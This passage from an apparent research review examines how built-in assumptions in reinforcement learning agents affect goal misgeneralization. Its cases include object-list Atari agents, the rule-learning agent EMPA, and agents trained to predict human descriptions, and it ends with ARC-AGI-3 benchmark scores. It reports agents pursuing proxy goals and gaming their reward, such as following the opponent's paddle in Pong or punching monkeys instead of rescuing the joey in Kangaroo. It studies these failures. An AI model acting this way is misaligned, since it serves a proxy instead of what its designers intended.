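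In *Kangaroo*, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total than the rescue does. Agents therefore tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Delfosse and colleagues used a different fix for this game, adding a reward for getting closer to the joey. SCoBots then completed the level, whereas without this reward they scored fairly high but did not reach the joey.

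In most of these experiments, the agents got their objects from a program that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory. Real cameras are less reliable. When the researchers made the program miss 5% of objects and misplace the rest by a few pixels, neural-network agents with the same inputs learned about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a version of SCoBots that instead uses an object detector trained on the screen images without labels.

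### A wrong goal or a lost skill?

Blüml and colleagues take a drop in score on an easier game as evidence that the agent had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. They also make the stronger claim that the agent is misaligned with the task's true goal. A score near the level of random play shows that the agent has stopped earning points, but not that it is pursuing something else. The drop might instead be a capability failure, as it seems to be with the recoloured boxer. PPO's score there fell from 99 to about the level of random play, and an agent that can't recognize its own boxer has no obvious goal left.

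*Pong* provides better evidence of a wrong goal. An agent that keeps its paddle level with a motionless opponent is still skilfully doing what it learned to do. This would count as goal misgeneralization even if the agent was always trying to return the ball and only misjudged where it was, because its behaviour would be the same and the definition given earlier doesn't require an inner representation of a goal. When the opponent is invisible, an agent that watches the screen has nothing to follow and should flounder. The same shortcut could therefore cause goal misgeneralization in one altered game and a capability failure in the other. This is an inference, because the published results give scores and not how closely the two paddles stayed level.

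The results on *Freeway* are harder to explain with a stable wrong goal. The researchers made two versions of the game in which every car was stopped, with the cars in different places in each. PPO scored 8 in the first and 39 in the second, while IMPALA scored 35 and 11. An agent that had learned to wait for a gap in moving traffic should have failed in both. These agents seem more likely to have learned reactions to particular arrangements of cars, and some of those reactions happened to work on the new screens.

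*Kangaroo* fits neither description well. An agent that relies on punching monkeys scores nothing once they are removed, but the game's scoring had favoured punching, so this is specification gaming and not goal misgeneralization. A second problem is that PPO still scored 0 when Delfosse and colleagues, in the first *HackAtari* paper, trained it from the start on the version without monkeys and coconuts, presumably because it never came across the joey. In *Pong*, PPO trained against the opponent that stands still reached 18 points, so the algorithm can learn that game.

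The condition Shah's team set, though, is that a little tuning would be enough for the existing agent. Briefly training the original *Pong* agent against the motionless opponent would therefore be a closer test than training a new one. Until someone does that, the scores are good evidence that agents rely on shortcuts but weaker evidence about which goals they have.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, acknowledges part of this problem. They rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that anyone can edit the rules, and tested PPO agents that play from pixels on 15 of them. The agents' scores again fell on most of the altered games, including simplified ones. But the researchers concede that some alterations may change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes the scores hard to compare. They recommend reporting changes to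 appearance, rules and reward separately.

### Measuring positions from the player

An object list can also create a weakness that pixels don't have, because most of these lists measure positions from a corner of the screen. When Blüml and colleagues swapped the starting places of the two boxers, the agent with the plain list fell from 87 points to −35, while PPO on pixels fell only from 99 to 57. SCoBots, whose tree can use distances between objects, rose from 51 to 63.

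Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix this by measuring every position from a chosen reference object, usually the player. If object $i$ is at $p_i$ and the reference at $p_{\text{ref}}$, the agent receives the difference. Moving the whole scene by $b$ then changes nothing:

$$(p_i+b)-(p_{\text{ref}}+b)=p_i-p_{\text{ref}}.$$

Over 13 Atari games, switching from positions measured from the corner to relative positions raised the main transformer-based agent's score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. On the *HackAtari* variations, the same agent lost 30% of its score with positions measured from the corner and 4% with relative ones. For a simpler network, the loss fell from 62% to 7%. PPO on pixels also lost only 7%, far less than the 2025 results would suggest, because the two studies used different variations and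 measures. Relative positions therefore brought the object-centric agents roughly level with the pixel-based one on these variations. The object-centric agents did clearly better when the researchers shifted the whole picture, a change that made the pixel-based agent lose 88% of its score.

A person still has to choose the reference object. In a simple game of tag, an agent caught its target 22.4 times per episode when the researchers measured positions from the player and 20.7 times when they measured from the target. When they measured from an irrelevant moving object, it caught the target 0.7 times, compared with 1.8 times for an agent given ordinary coordinates.

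Relative positions also wouldn't remove the shortcut in *Pong*. The rule in SCoBots's tree already used one, the vertical distance between the two paddles. An agent that measures everything from its own paddle would get both that distance and the distance to the ball as inputs, and would have no reason to rely on the ball instead.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that objects are not enough, but they still see human-like biases as the best route to agents that act for the right reasons. They suggest adding models of physics and of cause and effect, reusable skills and an understanding of what others want. They mention 2025 agents with causal models but did not test any. Agents that plan with learned rules are closely related. Their own results only partly support their view. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, but IMPALA, which has no built-in notion of objects, still typically scored above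 the professional testers' level on the variations.

### When the list is worth having

In *Boxing*, whether an object list helps depends on what changes after training. The agent with the list scores 87 whatever the boxer's colour, while PPO on pixels scores 99 with the usual colour and −1 with a new one. If the colour changes in a share $s$ of matches, the pixel-based agent averages $99-100s$, so the list is better when $s$ is above 12%. If the boxers' starting places change instead, the pixel-based agent is better at every value of $s$. A designer would therefore need to know which kind of change to expect. To get the list's protection against new colours without its weakness to new positions, the designer would also have to choose a good way to describe positions.

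In *Pong*, the object prior did not favour the intended goal over the proxy, because the ball and the opponent's paddle are both objects. But it did make the error easier to foresee once the researchers had turned the policy into a tree. Maps of important screen regions had suggested that the pixel-based agents were playing sensibly. The tree included a rule comparing the two paddles, and anyone who knew the game could work out from it what would happen if the opponent stopped moving. Delfosse and colleagues read that rule before they built the games in which it failed.

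## Agents that learn a game's rules as objects, physics and goals

An agent with a list of objects still has to learn from reward which of them matter, and in *Pong* several agents settled on the wrong paddle. Theory-based reinforcement learning gives an agent the stronger assumption that a game consists of kinds of object, rules for what happens when two objects touch, and conditions for winning and losing. The agent looks for the rules and conditions that best explain what it has seen, and uses this theory of the game to plan. The theory includes the win condition, so people can read what the agent currently takes the goal to be.

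*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes an early relative of this approach, an agent that learns causal rules about objects and reasons backward from a desired result to the actions that would produce it. Without retraining, it transferred to altered versions of *Breakout* better than two neural-network agents of the time.

The first full theory-based agent was EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent). Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built it for *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, the study in which people played games made of plain blocks.

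### What a theory can contain

EMPA's theories are written in part of the Video Game Description Language, a compact language for Atari-like games. In these theories, each kind of object can stay still, wander at random, fly in a straight line, or chase or flee something. Each pair of kinds has rules for what happens when they touch. The theories allow 14 effects, such as blocking, picking up, teleporting and destroying. A rule can also depend on what the player carries, so that a door opens only for a player with a key.

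Every win or loss condition is that the number of objects of some kind reaches zero. "Collect the diamonds" becomes "win when no diamonds are left". "Reach the flag" becomes "win when no flags are left", because the flag disappears when the player touches it.

With ten kinds of object, this language allows more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ different games. EMPA can still learn quickly because it assumes that objects of one kind behave alike and that the same contact always has the same effect. Ten kinds make only 45 pairs, and a single contact reveals most of how a pair interacts. If each of 100 objects on the screen could follow its own rules, EMPA would have 4,950 pairs to test.

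### From a collision to a rule

EMPA starts with the same prior probability for every theory. At each step, the likelihood of a set of contact rules is

$$p=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon & \text{if the rules explain every event, and every event they predict occurs}\\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and that only four things could happen when the player touches a yellow block: the block disappears, the block moves, the player bounces back, or nothing changes. Each possibility starts at 25%. The player touches the block and it disappears. The probability of the rule "yellow blocks disappear on contact" is now

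$$\frac{0.25\times0.99}{0.25\times0.99+3\times0.25\times0.01}\approx0.97,$$

and a second contact with the same result raises it to 99.97%.

EMPA simplifies this by keeping only the most likely contact rules and revising them when an observation contradicts them. Suppose a door has always blocked the player, then opens while the player is carrying a key. EMPA assumes that some condition explains the difference and adopts the smallest one that fits. Here it infers that the door opens for a player with a key, which it can do without prior knowledge of what keys are for.

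### Deciding what to touch

In a new game, EMPA plans routes to objects it has not yet touched, because it needs to learn what happens on contact. After it picks up a key, it sets out to touch everything again, since the key might let it walk through walls or survive spiders. When it discovers that it can reduce the number of some kind of object, it tries to get that number to zero, in case this ends the game.

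EMPA plans by using its theory to simulate possible actions and searching through the results, at first considering up to 1,000 imagined states. A win is usually too far away to find directly, so its search gives credit for partial progress, such as having one fewer diamond left, and a little for getting closer to the nearest diamond. It drops imagined states that contain nothing new. EMPA plans again if its own position differs from what it predicted or a nearby dangerous object does something unexpected.

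### How quickly it learned

The researchers took 27 games, 17 of them from an existing competition, and altered them to make 90 in total. Each has four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. They recruited 300 people, who played six games each, and told them only which keys they could use and that they should try to work out how each game worked. The measure of learning efficiency was

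$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}.$$

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games and higher than people's on about two-thirds. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning agent that learns from pixels, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, people and EMPA could finish within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million. Rainbow, a later agent designed to learn faster, did no better on average.

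A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a player who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps is only about six times as efficient as one who wins two levels in the same time. EMPA also had advantages that people lacked. It received a description of the objects instead of a picture, and was told from the start which object it controlled and which were walls. It also had up to 24 hours to compute its moves, and the game paused while it did so.

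The gap between EMPA and DDQN is too large for these advantages to matter much, but it doesn't show which part of EMPA is responsible. DDQN is still exploring mostly at random during the 1,000 or so steps in which people usually finish. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's exploration with random actions, EMPA failed badly in games that require a long sequence of steps before the first win. Removing its planning aids also made it fail at some games. The rule language alone therefore isn't enough for fast learning. Every version of EMPA kept the rule language, so no ablation tested how much it contributed.

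### What people expect beyond the rule language

EMPA lacks some expectations that people have, such as that most games have only one way to win. It may therefore keep looking for other ways after it has found one.

Pouncy and Gershman distinguish between syntactic biases, which limit the form a theory can take, and semantic biases, which make some contents more likely than others. For illustration, "rules concern pairs of objects" would be a syntactic bias, and "things that chase the player are probably dangerous" would be a semantic one. Unlike the expectation about keys, this semantic bias doesn't depend on what an object looks like. Syntactic biases alone weren't enough to match human learning.

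Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) scanned people's brains while they learned Atari-style games and found some evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents such theories.

Physics priors can be looser than written rules. For example, a neural network can receive the scene as separate objects and learn how they behave. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* reports that this format helped a network learn physical expectations. The researchers speculate that it stops the network from fitting accidental details of its training data.

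### Which win condition?

Each level of a game has a new layout, so an agent that had learned to go to the door's old position would fail. EMPA finds the door wherever it is, which is roughly what the agents trained on coins and cheese failed to do. But the win condition stays the same throughout a game, and the researchers did not set out to separate two conditions that had always coincided. Most of their evidence therefore concerns how quickly EMPA learns, and its design is a better basis for predicting how it would handle an ambiguous goal.

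EMPA never played CoinRun, but its language can't express "go right" as a goal, because win conditions count objects and can't refer to positions. An agent with this language would have to consider the coin. For the same reason, it could not learn the intended goal if the designer wanted the player to reach an unmarked place at the end of the level.

When two win conditions both fit the evidence, EMPA keeps both and tries to satisfy them together. Suppose a coin always lies on top of a flag, and both disappear as the player wins. In a new level where they are apart, EMPA would try to reach both. If it reached the flag first and the game continued, it would learn that the flag isn't enough to win. If it reached the coin first and won, it wouldn't learn whether the flag also works. Trying for both is sensible if, for instance, the detour adds 20 steps and pursuing the wrong condition would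 waste 100, because the detour then saves steps on average whenever the chance of choosing wrongly is above 20%.

The strategy is riskier when testing a goal can do harm. In one version of a game called *Butterflies*, the player can destroy cocoons but loses if none are left. EMPA tries to remove all the objects of any kind it can, so it would presumably destroy every cocoon, lose and learn from the loss. That uses up only one attempt at a game, but a household robot couldn't safely discover what its owner wants by removing each kind of object in turn.

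EMPA's goal of winning is also fixed. It learns what causes a win, but its planner always pursues wins and ignores points when it assigns a value to a state. In *Lemmings*, the player helps a group of creatures reach an exit and loses a point for every shovelful of dirt. EMPA would have no reason to dig less in this game than in a version where digging earned points. If the designer cared about points, EMPA would be pursuing an unintended goal that its makers had built in. The published comparison doesn't reveal this because it counts levels won.

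If an agent represents its goal separately from the game's rules, a designer can change the goal without retraining the agent. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that skilled players can switch goals with little or no new learning because they can combine what they know about a game with any new reward. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that EMPA could use its learned rules to lose as quickly as possible, or to touch every kind of object once. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The CoinRun agent has no separately stated goal that a designer could rewrite.

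### When a game does not fit the language

A serious objection to these results is that EMPA searches for theories in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the same language people used to write the games, so the true rules are usually among its candidates. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether their approach would work as well in environments that match the language less closely.

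The company VERSES built ten arcade-style games around the core priors it wanted to use. Objects in the games affect each other only on contact or at a short distance, and events that earn points do so immediately. Tests on such games can show that the right priors make learning fast, but not how often those priors will be right elsewhere.

In *Avoidgeorge*, one of EMPA's own games, a character called George annoys citizens by touching them. The player wins by keeping some citizens calm for 500 steps and loses if none remain calm. EMPA cannot express a condition about time, yet it learned this game about as fast as people did. The most likely explanation is that it learned what makes the player lose and avoided that until it won. If so, it behaved as the designer intended without having the right theory of how to win, and someone reading its theory would not have learned why the level ended.

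A game with chance effects could lead EMPA to a false rule. In an invented example, touching a green block is fatal half the time, at random. The player survives the first contact, picks up a coin and then dies on the second. Because EMPA assumes that identical contacts have identical effects, it would revise its rules to say that green blocks kill players who carry coins. It might then avoid coins that it needs. Tsividis and colleagues think an extended version could learn probabilistic effects. People can also start with a false assumption about physics, but those who played with rotated gravity still finished in about three minutes.

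### Letting a language model write the rules

A more expressive language for writing rules would avoid some of these failures but would make the search harder. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the rules as a Python program. The agent, TheoryCoder, first takes up to ten random actions. GPT-4o then writes a function that predicts how each action changes the game. When a prediction fails, GPT-4o receives the error and revises the code.

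TheoryCoder finished all 39 levels in a test on four games, including two that EMPA had played poorly. It made 11 calls to GPT-4o in total. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024 that planned its moves directly, failed 17 of the levels. Much stronger models have come out since, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether today's models need such a program.

One of the games was *Baba Is You*, in which players push words to change the rules. In one level, the player has to push rocks into goop, which removes both. GPT-4o first wrote a rule that removed only the rocks, then one that removed the goop at the wrong moment. Its third revision was irrelevant, and the fourth was correct. The finished program also worked in 40 levels of another version of the game without further learning, whether the winning object was a flag, a key or a ball.

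For that result, the researchers wrote the goal of each level and the abstract actions for reaching it, so TheoryCoder only had to learn how the game responds to its moves. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, TheoryCoder-2, which also has the language model write the abstract actions. In harder levels, it reuses what it learned about picking up keys and unlocking doors, and it uses the language model much less. But the prompt still describes the final goal, so neither agent had to infer the goal from a reward that fitted several possibilities.

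Python can express almost any rule, so it excludes far fewer wrong theories than EMPA's language does. Which of the remaining theories the agent adopts then depends on what the language model tends to write, and object names can influence that. When the researchers gave open and closed doors separate names, "open_door" and "closed_door", TheoryCoder-2 wrongly assumed that open doors would vanish from the game's description. It did not make this mistake when they described a door as one object that could be closed or locked. Anticipating this error requires knowing how the model responds to names, which is harder than reading a list of 14 contact effects.

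Other successors change the theory's source or purpose. In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents learn from others' verbal guidance as well as from direct experience. In *WorldLLM* (2025), a language model's theories need only improve its predictions, and the researchers state that they are not trying to produce correct theories. Such a theory may help an agent act while giving a misleading account of the game.

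### Reading the goal before the agent acts

EMPA's bias favours the intended goal when the designer wants the player to touch or clear some kind of object, as in most of its games. It rules out proxies based on position but keeps several based on objects under consideration. When its language can't express a game's rules, EMPA can adopt false rules or succeed for reasons that its theory of the game leaves out.

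An explicit goal makes some errors easy to foresee, but someone has to notice what the goal leaves out. In *Sokoban*, the player has to push every box into a hole. To make planning faster, Ahmed and colleagues gave TheoryCoder the subgoal of getting one box into a hole at a time. An agent could achieve this while pushing another box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, so they added the condition that no box may be stuck. Anyone who knows *Sokoban* could have spotted the problem by reading the subgoal, without first watching the agent lose.

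## Agents trained to predict how people describe a task

EMPA's makers had to specify in advance what kinds of rules a game could have. People also reveal what they expect when they describe things. Someone may call eight red tiles on a grid "a U shape", which is shorter than listing eight positions and treats the tiles as one object. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, trained agents to predict such descriptions while learning to act. The agents got better at patterns that people find easy and worse at those people find hard.

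### Learning how to learn

The researchers used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In an outer loop, rewards from many tasks gradually change the network's weights. In an inner loop, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to the current task by remembering what it has seen and done in it.

Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, illustrate the result with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long. Their average length is 14.3 centimetres. Suppose the mean lengths of insect species average 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule then gives a prediction of about 13.8 centimetres for the next insect. A network trained on many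 species can come close to this prediction without being given the formula or changing its weights. The mix of training tasks acts as its prior, so an agent should do best on the kind of task it trained on.

### People and agents on matched boards

Each task in these studies is a grid of covered tiles with one red tile showing. The player uncovers one tile at a time and has to find all the red ones while uncovering as few others as possible.

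In an earlier study, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) generated 7×7 boards from eight rules, such as rectangles, pyramids and symmetrical patterns, and made a control set for each rule. For each control set, they trained a neural network to fill in a missing tile on the rule's boards, then had it repeatedly recolour random grids, one tile at a time. The resulting boards closely matched the originals in how many tiles were red and how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, but no rule had produced them.

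The researchers tested 800 people, who had no practice, and agents trained separately on each set of boards. People did better on the boards made by rules than on the control boards, and agents did better on the control boards. People beat the agents on seven of the eight rules, while the agents beat people on seven of the eight control sets. Three other kinds of network also did better on the control boards. The exceptions were symmetry, where people did no better than on its control set, and rectangles and crosses, where the main agent did better on the real shapes than on their controls.

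The agent and people also differed in their individual choices. On a partly uncovered pyramid, the agent clicked below the base, where red tiles never appear, while most people filled in the base. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to pick a tile that symmetry ruled out.

Kumar's team mentions two possible explanations. One is that people already know what a rectangle is. The other is that a neural network made the control boards, which may therefore contain regularities that suit neural networks.

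### Boards made from people's guesses

For the main study, the researchers replaced the eight rules with people's expectations. They showed 272 people 4×4 boards with one tile covered, told them that a very simple rule had generated the board, and asked them to guess the covered tile's colour. The next person saw the board with that answer filled in and a different tile covered.

This is Gibbs sampling with people in place of a computer. If $x_i$ is the covered tile and $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the board, each answer is a draw from $p(x_i\mid x_{-i})$, and a long chain of answers produces each board with about the probability it has under people's shared prior $p(x)$. If a board had only two tiles, and people gave the covered one its neighbour's colour 90% of the time, the two tiles would match on 90% of the boards in the chain. With 100 chains and 15 passes over 16 tiles, the experiment collected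 24,000 answers. The researchers kept the 500 most frequent boards, many of which contain lines, squares or other connected shapes. The instruction to think of a simple rule presumably made such boards more common than people would expect them to be among grids in general.

The researchers again made control boards with a neural network, which predicted missing tiles with over 99% accuracy. The control boards had an average of 7.4 red tiles, compared with 8.4 for the human-like boards. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), but the held-out control set had only 25 boards, a small sample for detecting a difference of one tile.

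To allow for harder and easier boards, the researchers compared each player with a simple strategy that picks random covered tiles next to red ones. If this strategy uncovers $\mu$ wrong tiles on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a player who uncovers $w$ wrong tiles scores

$$z=\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma},$$

so lower is better. With invented numbers, someone who uncovers 2 wrong tiles where the strategy averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 scores −2.

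### A second thing to predict

The researchers collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of the 500 boards. A pretrained language model turned each description into a vector $\psi$ of 768 numbers. While the agent played, the part of its network that processed the partly covered board also had to predict the vector for the whole board. The quantity that training reduces is

$$L=L_{\text{play}}+c\,L_{\text{describe}},$$

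where $L_{\text{play}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_{\text{describe}}$ is the mean squared error of the predicted vector, and $c$, about 0.49 here, sets how much the description matters. The agent doesn't receive the description as an instruction, and the description doesn't change its reward. After training, the agent plays without any text.

Other agents predicted something other than people's descriptions. One predicted template descriptions, which listed the row and column of every red tile. Another predicted the colours of all the tiles. Two more predicted encodings from DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs that draw each board by moving a pen. In one version, DreamCoder could also turn pieces of program that it often reused into new commands. One of these commands draws the shape that people called a U.

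All the agents trained only on human-like boards. The table shows which kind of new board each player did better on, and how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

| Player | Better on | p |
|---|---|---|
| People | Human-like boards | < 0.0001 |
| Agent with nothing extra to predict | Control boards | < 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting human descriptions | Human-like boards | < 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting template descriptions | Control boards | 0.0016 |
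| Agent predicting programs with learned commands | Human-like boards | < 0.0001 |
| Agent predicting programs without them | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Agent predicting the tiles | No significant difference | 0.25 |

Binz and colleagues call the second row "quite astonishing", because that agent did better on boards unlike those it had trained on.

### Fewer errors on one kind of board, more on the other

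The agent trained to predict human descriptions did better on human-like boards than the agent that had nothing extra to predict (p < 0.0001), but worse on control boards (p = 0.021). Predicting programs with learned commands also helped on human-like boards and hurt on control boards. The human-like bias therefore shifted some errors from human-like boards to control boards, while predicting template descriptions or the tiles reduced errors on both.

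The evidence for the loss is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The researchers also tuned the plain agent's training settings separately from the other agents'. But the agents trained on template and human descriptions shared the same settings, and the template-trained agent improved on control boards, so the settings alone don't explain the loss.

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same trade-off in an earlier workshop paper, *Using Natural Language to Guide Meta-Learning Agents towards Human-like Inductive Biases*. They asked some people to describe the boards in as few words as possible. The agent trained on these short descriptions beat people and every other agent on human-like boards, but on control boards it did worse than people and even worse than picking random neighbours of red tiles.

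The p-values show how reliable the differences are but not how large, so calculating a break-even point requires invented numbers. If human descriptions improved the score by 0.6 on human-like boards and worsened it by 0.2 on control boards, they would help overall when more than 25% of the boards were human-like. If predicting the tiles improved the score by 0.4 on human-like boards and 0.2 on control boards, human descriptions would be the better choice only when more than 67% were human-like. A designer who doesn't know which kinds of task the agent will face might reasonably prefer to train it to predict the tiles, which is also cheaper. The descriptions for this study cost $1,844 and covered 500 boards of 16 tiles, and Kumar and colleagues expect the cost to become prohibitive for larger environments.

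### Why a short description might help

Kumar and colleagues attribute the human-like bias to compression through abstract concepts. Both "a U shape" and a reusable command that draws a U replace a list of positions with one concept, and an agent that learns to predict them may learn to represent boards in the same terms. The bias can't come from extra information, since the template and the tiles specify the board completely.

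Description lengths support this. Boards that people described more briefly tended to have shorter programs when DreamCoder could save commands. When it couldn't, the correlation was not significant, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034).

The language model that encoded the text could also have put the template at a disadvantage, for reasons unrelated to abstraction. The model learned from ordinary sentences, so it may distinguish "a U shape" from "a line" much better than it distinguishes two lists of coordinates. This objection applies less to the workshop comparison between short and detailed descriptions, because people wrote both in ordinary English and the shorter ones had the stronger effect.

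### When the reward fits three goals

In all of these experiments, the goal was to uncover the red tiles, on the control boards as well as the others. An agent that clicked below the pyramid was still looking for red tiles but had guessed wrong about where they were. The results are therefore about human-like strategy, not about whether an agent pursues the intended goal or a proxy.

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, had already used a similar method with an ambiguous reward. Their agent moved around a room with several objects and got a reward for choosing the odd one out. In training, the same object stood out by its colour, shape and texture, so the reward fitted three goals. In the test, one object stood out by its colour, another by its shape and a third by its texture.

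Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Others also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as that the chosen object was the only square one. These agents chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, whichever it was, although the reward did not favour it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in agents that only imitated an expert.

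The explanations came from a program and the agents started with no knowledge of language, so human-like wording can't account for the effect. It depended on somebody having decided which feature the explanations would mention. As with an instruction, a person who says "this one, because it is square" doesn't have to notice that colour also fits the reward. But a description such as "a red square" mentions both features, so it would probably still be unclear which one the reward depends on. The human descriptions in the tile study cover what is on the board, and such descriptions need not include the reason for a reward.

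The agents also had to predict the explanations to benefit from them. Receiving them as an input didn't help, probably because the agents could ignore them, as one CoinRun agent seems to have ignored its CLIP score. Explanations chosen at random didn't help either.

In a harder version, the rewarded feature changed between episodes. The agent had three trials in which it could change an object's colour, shape or texture, then choose the odd one out and see whether that earned a reward. A fourth trial, worth ten times as much, tested what it had learned. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. Meta-learning can therefore teach an agent to find out which feature is rewarded, instead of giving it a fixed preference for one. As with EMPA, this works only where a wrong try does no harm, and the agent must still receive rewards after training.

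### Later versions and other sources of the bias

More recent work makes the text easier to obtain. *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction* (2025) trains a navigation agent to predict descriptions of its own actions. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a simulator's internal state can be used to generate sentences about what the task is, what to do next and whether the last action helped, without human labelling. These sentences can direct an agent to the right feature only if the programmer knows which feature that is. They are also closer to Kumar's templates than to the human descriptions, so they may not teach the agent what makes a pattern simple to people.

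Researchers can also train a network without descriptions, using tasks sampled from an explicit model of human expectations, as in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). This requires knowing which biases people have, and the paper notes that in some cases that question is far from settled.

The original gap between people and agents may also be smaller now. Kumar's agents were small networks that learned from scratch. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases, including some towards rules and towards learning from a few examples. An agent built on such a network might recognize a pyramid without anyone describing it.

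### What the words can settle

Training an agent to predict descriptions favours the intended goal when the descriptions include the correct reason for a reward. If the designer wanted the agent to follow shape but the explanations were about texture, the same training would make it follow texture just as closely. When the environment doesn't fit the descriptions, as on the control boards, the agent can do worse than it would have without them.

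People might foresee that an agent trained on human descriptions will struggle with boards that look random, because they struggle with them too. But these agents were compared with people on scores, not on which tiles they picked, and similar scores can come from different choices. An agent that predicts explanations gives a more direct warning, because people can read the sentence it produces. If it is supposed to collect square things and its sentence mentions red, someone could stop it before it acts. However, one part of the network produces the sentence and another chooses the action, so in an unfamiliar situation the agent could mention shape and still choose by colour.

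## Language models playing games without instructions

Large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them many human expectations about new tasks, such as what keys and coins are for, without anyone having to collect descriptions for them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small video games in which most of this knowledge is useless, because nothing in them has a familiar meaning and nobody tells the player what to do. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, but by November three of them scored between 97.7% and 100%.

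### Games built on core knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on machine intelligence, set up its own studio to make the games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

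The designers let the games rely only on core knowledge: objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as inside and outside, gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals. The games can't contain letters, numbers, pictures of things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Players therefore have to work out the goal from how things look and behave, as people did when they played the key-and-door game with its meanings masked.

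The models get one hint, the sentence "Your goal is to win" in their prompt. As with EMPA, the goal of winning is fixed, but the player has to discover what counts as winning.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two testers finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers solved each one. A game that only 30% of people could finish would still pass this test about 85% of the time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

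The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 would get 1%, though in practice the testers stop it after five times as many actions as people take. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%. It could score 0.5% by finishing that level in every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as people, or by finishing it as efficiently as people in one game out of 13.

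### Eight months of scores

The results depend on the harness, the software that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's actions back to the game. They also depend on which games the model plays, because 25 of the games are public and easier than the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What the model keeps between actions | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its replies | Private | 0.5% |
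| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its replies | Private | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Its replies | Private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its replies | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its reasoning, and a summary of older events | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Notes it chooses to write | Private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning, and a summary of older events | Private | 99.9% |
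| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | Private | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | Private | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | Private | 100.0% |

In March, Opus 4.6 scored highest of four models, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July and completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

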